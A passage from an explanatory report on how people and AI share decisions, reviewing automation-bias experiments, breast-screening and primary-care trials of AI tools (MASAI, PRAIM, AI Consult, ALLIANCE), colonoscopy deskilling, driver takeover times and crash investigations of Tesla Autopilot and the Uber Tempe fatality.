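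Some of this deference was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had warned them that the classification might be untested. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate bias from a sensible habit of following established protocols. The physicians also had little evidence against the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other, too few to rule out a real difference of 20 points in how well the drug worked. The researchers did not include a group who received the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments do not show that people defer to AI more than to other authorities. The results do make it doubtful that doctors will discover a faulty classification just by using it.

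### Can people oversee machines?

Many laws rely on people to do what the physicians in these experiments failed to do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the policy researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to provide it. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person in charge. This counts against the accountability argument, because a doctor who signs off every decision may take the blame for errors that nobody could reasonably expect the doctor to catch.

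In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

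Part of the difficulty may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case, as it was with the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. People who review decisions one at a time are better placed to notice a missing document or an absurd result than a difference in rates between groups.

Supporters of combined decisions can reply that most of these experiments tested a poor arrangement, in which a person receives advice on every case and has to guess when it is wrong. One alternative is to divide the cases between person and machine. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team at Harvard tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, this time because they gave its output too little weight. AI help was most useful when the doctor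 was unsure and the AI was confident. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, with AI advice only when the doctors are unsure. The theorem by Peng and colleagues suggests checking against past cases that the AI's confident readings are more accurate than the doctors'.

Margondai and colleagues propose a broader division of labour, in which people specify the task, verify the results and oversee the system instead of doing part of the routine work. Giving people the job of verification makes sense if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A doctor can check that a cited guideline exists much faster than she can search the literature. But checking software's reading of a mammogram may mean reading the whole image again, and the radiologist would be as prone to automation bias as before.

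Another remedy is to show the advice only after the person has committed to an answer, so that they have to think about the case first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the model's opinion second had about the same overall score as those who saw it first, and scored 9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model was usually right in that trial, so anything that made doctors follow it more would have raised their scores. Showing advice later is more likely to help where the machine is often wrong. It also records the doctor's unaided answer, which a hospital needs for measuring appropriate reliance or for learning to defer.

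The third possibility is to train people. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes using a small set of example cases to teach them a system's strengths and weaknesses. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general, so in practice teachers would have to settle for a good one. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI, and a warning about its possible errors reduced the AI's influence on their own judgements. Such a warning is easy to give, but it could also make people reject good advice.

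Green proposes making institutions responsible. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review both. A hospital could collect such evidence with the methods in these experiments. It could include cases where the advice is known to be wrong in a test set, have some doctors read the cases with the advice and others without it, and count how many of the advice's errors each group makes.

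## Clinical trials of doctors working with AI

Most laboratory experiments use written cases or old scans, so nobody's health depends on the answers. Trials in working hospitals and clinics are slower and more expensive, but investigators can record what happens to real patients. They resemble the trial that the interviewee from a Swedish medical organisation described to Habibullah and Horkoff. A trial can establish different things depending on whether it compares a doctor who has a machine with a doctor who has none, with two doctors, or with the machine alone.

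### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software can pick out the mammograms that need only one reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading.

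1. A program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its settings put about a tenth of all examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas, but radiologists have instructions to display the marks only at the end of their reading.
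4. If an examination is among the riskiest 1%, they should call the woman back for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. They can refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without the program. Sixteen radiologists took part, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they could not choose the method they preferred. The program failed on 342 examinations in the AI group, which then got an ordinary reading. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the results show how the method works in practice, including when the program fails.

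| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, close to the 45% expected if exactly a tenth of the examinations had two readers and the rest had one. They found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and raised almost the same number of false alarms, 772 compared with 765. The share of call-backs that found cancer therefore rose from about 26% to 30%.

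Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that the frequency of interval cancers is a central measure of how effective a screening test is.

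MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than an acceptable margin set in advance. Investigators choose this design when the new method has another advantage, in this case a lower workload. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, or roughly one extra case for every 2,800 women, and calculated that they needed 100,000 participants to test it.

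The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the other group's, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the method narrowly passed. The result does not show that the AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1; the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reports a 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

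The gain in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but the AI group has 65 more known cancers. Its radiologists found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest are probably cancers that the next screening round would have found, or that would never have troubled the woman. Finding either kind raises the calculated sensitivity, but early treatment may help women with the first kind, whereas finding the second is overdiagnosis and leads to unnecessary treatment.

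There is some evidence against a large amount of overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue and often never does. However, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

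MASAI compared readings by one or two radiologists using AI with readings by two radiologists without it. This is the useful comparison for a hospital short of radiologists, and the trial is good evidence that the software can take over much of the second reader's work. The trial cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks, because no group of radiologists used the scores without ever seeing the marks. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. That is right, but the trial also provides no evidence against replacing them, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

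The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they cannot say whether the method works equally well for all groups of patients. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, raises these limitations in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), but considers the trial better evidence than any earlier technical validation. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening.

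### Breast screening in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, but its researchers did not assign women to groups at random. Two radiologists read each woman's examination, and for each examination either could choose to use a viewer with AI. If at least one of them did, the examination counted in the AI group. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

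The software labels more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads these examinations without a warning, and the software displays one and marks the suspicious area only if the radiologist finds nothing. This order should limit automation bias. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 warnings and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings the radiologists rejected had cancer.

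Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI viewer caused a serious problem. Some used it to read examinations the software had labelled "normal", then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. Cancers therefore ended up disproportionately in the comparison group, and Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the radiologists involved and the software's label, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

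| | AI, unadjusted | No AI, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Precision of a call-back | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists detected 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment also reversed the result for call-backs, presumably because the radiologists who used the AI most tended to call back more women anyway. The conclusion that AI finds more cancers without more call-backs therefore depends on the statistical model. To check the model, the researchers applied it to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and it estimated an effect of only 0.8%. But the interval around that estimate was wide (−9.9% to 11.6%), so the model may still be somewhat biased.

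Much of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Its detection rate rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis and say that the effect on interval cancers will become clear only after two to three years of follow-up. PRAIM shows that the method can work with many radiologists and five makes of machine, but MASAI is better evidence of benefit because it assigned participants at random and measured interval cancers.

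### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Primary care covers every kind of complaint, so it is a broader task than breast screening, which ends in a yes or no. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, developed a tool called AI Consult for its clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Whenever an officer finishes an important part of a patient's electronic record, the language model GPT-4o checks it in the background. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must look at it before continuing but may then ignore it.

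Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) first studied the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. They compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without access to the tool, and independent physicians looked for mistakes in the records. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and all those who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. When the researchers telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those seen by officers with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

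*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with patients' health as the main outcome. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult and left 51 without it. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

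The trial did not establish that AI Consult made any difference to treatment failure. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The raw odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were therefore 1.08 times as high with the tool, which suggests slight harm. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests that the tool reduced the odds by 23%, but its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08 and so includes 1, the value for no difference.

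The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because patients in the two groups attended different clinics and saw different officers. For example, patients at one clinic may be sicker than those at another.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 800 (2.0%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 24 of 800 (3.0%) |
| Both clinics | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |

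In this invented example, AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic. Yet the AI group does worse overall, because most of its patients come from clinic B. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

The real trial was similarly uneven because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the officer. Their estimates for individual clinics favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16, although each was very imprecise. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but a result that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one that also appears in the raw counts.

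In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients. The results therefore make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. The researchers identified no harm from the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

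### Expert ratings and patients' health

As in the earlier study, physicians on the Kenyan trial's panel gave higher ratings to consultations with AI Consult. They reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the completeness of the notes and the treatment plan. The two studies took place in the same clinics with almost the same tool, and both found clear improvements in the consultation records that experts reviewed but no clear improvement in patients' outcomes.

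One possible explanation is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a physician reading them later would see a fuller history and a better-argued plan even if the patient received the same treatment. The trial found no clear difference in several things that officers did, including how often they gave feverish patients antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits, and their ratings showed a bigger advantage for AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. The language models may have scored notes higher for being written in a model's style, or they may have detected more errors.

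Another explanation is that most errors have no visible effect within two weeks. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Together with the 16% reduction, this implies that physicians found such errors in roughly a third of the visits conducted without the tool. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, since many infections clear up even when the officer makes an error. Even a large fall in rated errors could therefore prevent only a few failures, and benefits from treating conditions such as high blood pressure would take years to appear.

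Expert-rated quality is a proxy for patient benefit, just as past costs were a proxy for medical need in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It is quicker to measure than recovery and can identify dangerous decisions before anyone is hurt. But the Kenyan studies have not shown that it predicts patients' outcomes, so a 16% fall in rated errors can't be taken as a 16% improvement in health. The trial's estimate is still compatible with a useful benefit, so it does not show that the ratings are worthless.

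The officers also did not follow much of the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% to some degree unsafe. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike Dratsch's radiologists, who followed wrong advice too readily in the laboratory, these officers often disregarded good advice. Better advice alone may therefore not help patients much. Apart from any effect on recovery, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

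### Certified software that saved time

Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a tool makes doctors more accurate. Prof. Valmed, a language-model system, received the EU's CE mark for medical use in March 2025. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to use either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources. The physicians diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, taken from published reports, and saw no patients.

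| | Prof. Valmed group | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the physicians using Prof. Valmed took less than half as long. The difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. The figures for accuracy before looking anything up come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), and the others come from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

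Physicians' accuracy rose by half over their first answers when they used Prof. Valmed, but it rose as much when they used ordinary sources such as a search engine or textbook. Without that comparison, the software would have appeared to be responsible for the gain. Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations did not include a comparison with ordinary sources.

ALLIANCE also tested the software by itself. Its first diagnosis was correct 33.3% of the time, the same rate as for the physicians who used it, so there was no sign that the two together did better than the software alone. The physicians' average confidence in their answers was 57%, far above their accuracy, and the researchers saw signs that many relied on the software too much. The trial used only three cases, so the percentages depend heavily on which diseases the researchers picked. Only about a quarter of the participants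 were rheumatologists. The time saving is large enough to be convincing, but it was measured on written cases and may shrink when the doctor also has to examine a patient.

### When endoscopists lose the software

Trials usually measure doctors' performance while the AI is available. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software that marks possible adenomas on the screen clearly raises this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because doctors found more small adenomas.

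In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have become used to such software perform without it. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, the adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In an analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before.

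The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Doctors might have been busier in the later period, for example, or reserved the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation. Other researchers followed endoscopists using AI over a long period and reported no evidence of lost skill.

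Even if AI caused the decline, Budzyń and colleagues' before-and-after figures cannot show whether the doctors became less skilled or only less attentive. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that doctors put less effort into their own decisions once a system is there to help. A reminder might quickly correct inattention, whereas a lost skill would require retraining.

Doctors with AI find more adenomas overall, but a decline can still matter even if the software is always meant to be on. Software sometimes fails, as it did for 342 women in MASAI, and a less attentive doctor is less likely to notice its mistakes. The effect may differ between settings. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which the officer's first entries set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the officers were learning from the tool, though they may also have been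 learning what to write to avoid an alert.

### The missing machine-only arm

To find out whether a combined decision achieves synergy, investigators need to know how well the machine does alone. Few clinical studies measure this.

| Study | People with the machine | Compared with | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists | Two radiologists | Not tested |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one using AI | Two radiologists | Simulated for "normal" scans |
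| AI Consult, both studies | Clinical officer | Clinical officer | Not tested |
| ALLIANCE | Physician | Physician with usual sources | Tested on three written cases |

The pooled laboratory experiments found no synergy on average, so the radiologists in MASAI did not necessarily improve on the software. They may have corrected many of its mistakes or only a few, or overruled it when it was right.

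ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study from 2023, came closer to answering this. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any scan the AI scored highly enough went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then directly compare what each combination of readers would have found in the same women. However, the "AI alone" only chose scans for discussion. Radiologists made the final decision, and no woman depended on the software alone.

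In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's researchers and their partners in the British health service ran their software on 115,973 old mammograms and compared it with the first radiologist who had read each one. The software found more of the cancers (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%), but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities are well below MASAI's, at least partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more of the cancers that appeared later. Old scans cannot show how the women would have fared if the software had decided on their care. The team also ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and found that the new images differed enough from the old ones that the software's cut-off needed adjusting.

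In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the software labelled "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with call-backs 15% lower. In the AI group, the software labelled 154,891 examinations normal. Radiologists called back 1,905 of these women, of whom 20 had cancer and 1,885 were false alarms. These figures show what the radiologists contributed by reading those examinations, though people would disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

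Machines make some medical decisions alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of software that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, without a specialist checking its results. In 900 people with diabetes, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and met the targets agreed with the FDA. The trial compared the software with a reference standard and had no group whose eyes a doctor assessed with the software's help, so it cannot show whether adding a doctor would have improved the results.

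Some of the obstacles to a machine-only arm are legal. German screening follows a binding national guideline under which two radiologists read each mammogram, so investigators could not simply leave them out. The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight makes a system with no doctor harder to justify, although it does not necessarily mean that a doctor must read every scan. Prof. Valmed's makers sell it as an assistant to physicians, not a replacement, so a trial that let it treat patients alone would go beyond that purpose. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the machine missed a cancer. A radiologist who misses one is an identifiable, licensed person who can be held responsible, but responsibility for a machine's error may be divided between its developer, the hospital and the staff who run it.

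The ethical objection is that patients in a machine-only group would lose a safeguard they normally have. The Swedish ethics authority let MASAI go ahead without each woman's written consent, as long as women could opt out. It might well have decided differently if no human had read some of the mammograms. Investigators should also be unsure which group will do better, and until recently few doctors would have expected software alone to match two radiologists. The expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also warned that a biased system could repeat its mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". A wrong cut-off like the one Google's team had to correct would affect every woman screened until somebody noticed.

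These are good reasons not to start by removing doctors from all decisions, but weaker reasons never to test a machine alone. Patients are also worse off if a human reader adds only false alarms, or if a shortage of radiologists delays their results. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI could replace double reading, after an assessment of the risks, benefits and legal consequences. Investigators could start with the examinations that software rates as least suspicious and randomly assign each to one radiologist or to none. A radiologist could read the unread ones a few weeks later as a safeguard, and the investigators could then count the cancers that each group would have missed.

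## Simulator studies, road records and crash investigations in driving

A radiologist can spend another minute on a doubtful scan, but a driver heading for a stopped lorry may have only a few seconds. How well people and machines can share the driving therefore depends heavily on timing and on what the person is doing when trouble starts.

### Four ways to share the driving

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself under all conditions. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, explains the intermediate levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, or partial automation, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must always stay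 alert. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, such as within one part of a city.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising partial automation | Watches the road throughout and corrects the software | Level 2 cars on sale to the public |
| Taking over on request | May do something else until the car asks | Level 3 cars, which are very rare |
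| Test driving | Watches an unfinished system and prevents its mistakes | Development cars |
| Remote assistance | Advises the car from a distance when it asks | Level 4 robotaxis (driverless taxis) |

All four are combined decisions. A test driver has much the same task as the owner of a Level 2 car, except that the test driver is paid and the software is unfinished. A remote adviser usually cannot prevent a crash, because the car has to deal with anything urgent before the adviser can answer.

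### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover time runs from a signal to take over, or the first sign of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time the driver has to notice the signal, understand it, decide what to do and move their hands and feet into position. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres.

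The average times for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers at the slow end had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what else affected the times.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
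| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 second |
| A sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer experiments. The effect of holding a device is also uncertain. In a statistical model that controlled for other differences between the experiments, holding a device added only about half a second in an urgent situation (2.71 seconds instead of 2.15).

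*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts distractions by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control more slowly when they were holding or looking at something, while listening and mental effort had no clear effect. One likely reason is that putting down a phone and reaching for the wheel takes longer than understanding an alarm.

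Drivers with more time take over more slowly because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. Those who rush sometimes brake or swerve dangerously, so a short takeover time is a poor target for designers. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which safety and comfort were best when drivers had about five or six more seconds after consciously resuming control. Adding the average takeover time brings the total to roughly eight seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 270 metres in that time, so it has to detect the problem from about that distance.

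Reviewers disagree about how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that it slowed takeovers by about half a second, presumably because drivers had to look around first. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeovers were faster in heavier traffic. Drivers may pay more attention when the road is busy, but experimenters also tend to create more urgent situations when they add other cars.

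Simulators are useful for comparing one alarm or distraction with another, but they are a poor guide to how often drivers will fail on the road. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which may make people slower to react. But participants also know that something is likely to happen within the hour, and many practise, whereas a commuter may go months without a takeover request.

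A more basic problem is that crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one. If 999 drivers respond within five seconds and the thousandth has fallen asleep, the average still looks safe. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results cannot show how much warning is safe.

### Supervising partial automation

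A driver using Level 2 automation has to notice the hazard without waiting for a request to take over. IIHS points out that supervising software is monotonous, so attention fades, and that many drivers trust it too much. In 2024 the institute rated 14 partial-automation systems on their safeguards, such as cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road. It rated 11 systems poor and only one acceptable. That year it also compared the crash records of cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that the technology prevents crashes.

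Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. According to Waymo's safety website, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. The person drives while the software monitors and steps in only when a collision is close. Partial automation reverses these roles, leaving the monitoring to the person, who gets bored and is worse at it than the software.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Tesla's partial-automation system, Autopilot, and published its conclusions in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use. It excluded about half, for example because data were missing or another driver was responsible, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

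- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

In the first group, the software did not avoid the obstacle and the driver did not make up for it. NHTSA had enough detail on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds, almost twice the average takeover time in the simulators. The last group consists of failed handovers, in which drivers had control of the steering but apparently did not realise it.

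NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design as well as the drivers. It found that drivers could use the system in many situations, but that the system did too little to keep them engaged. The agency also linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and checks, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether these were enough.

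The investigation cannot show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less common, because NHTSA did not compare crashes per mile with and without it. The list of crashes was also incomplete, since Tesla's cars generally sent crash data automatically only if an airbag or similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record.

### The test driver in Tempe

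In March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator behind the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
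| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision, and a built-in delay of one second begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software detected the woman early but failed to determine where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict her path. Its developers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. They had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. This is the same trade-off between precision and recall, but here the developers relied on the operator to prevent harm from missed detections. They had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had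 built into the car.

The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The handover could not have worked either, because the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact and the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments was 0.69 seconds. The operator therefore had to notice the danger unaided, after hours of routine driving in which the automation had usually worked. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and seldom checked whether they were paying attention. The NTSB listed the company's poor supervision and weak safety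 planning, along with the state's lack of oversight, as contributing causes.

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The case fits Ben Green's warning that human oversight can shift responsibility onto the person in charge. The operator neglected her job, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly.

### How many miles are enough

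Investigations can explain a crash but not show how often such crashes happen, so researchers also need to count crashes and miles driven. Deaths and injuries are easier to measure than trust or fairness, and counting them doesn't require people to rate how well the car drove, unlike Waymo's rater feedback score. But serious crashes are rare, which makes their frequency difficult to estimate.

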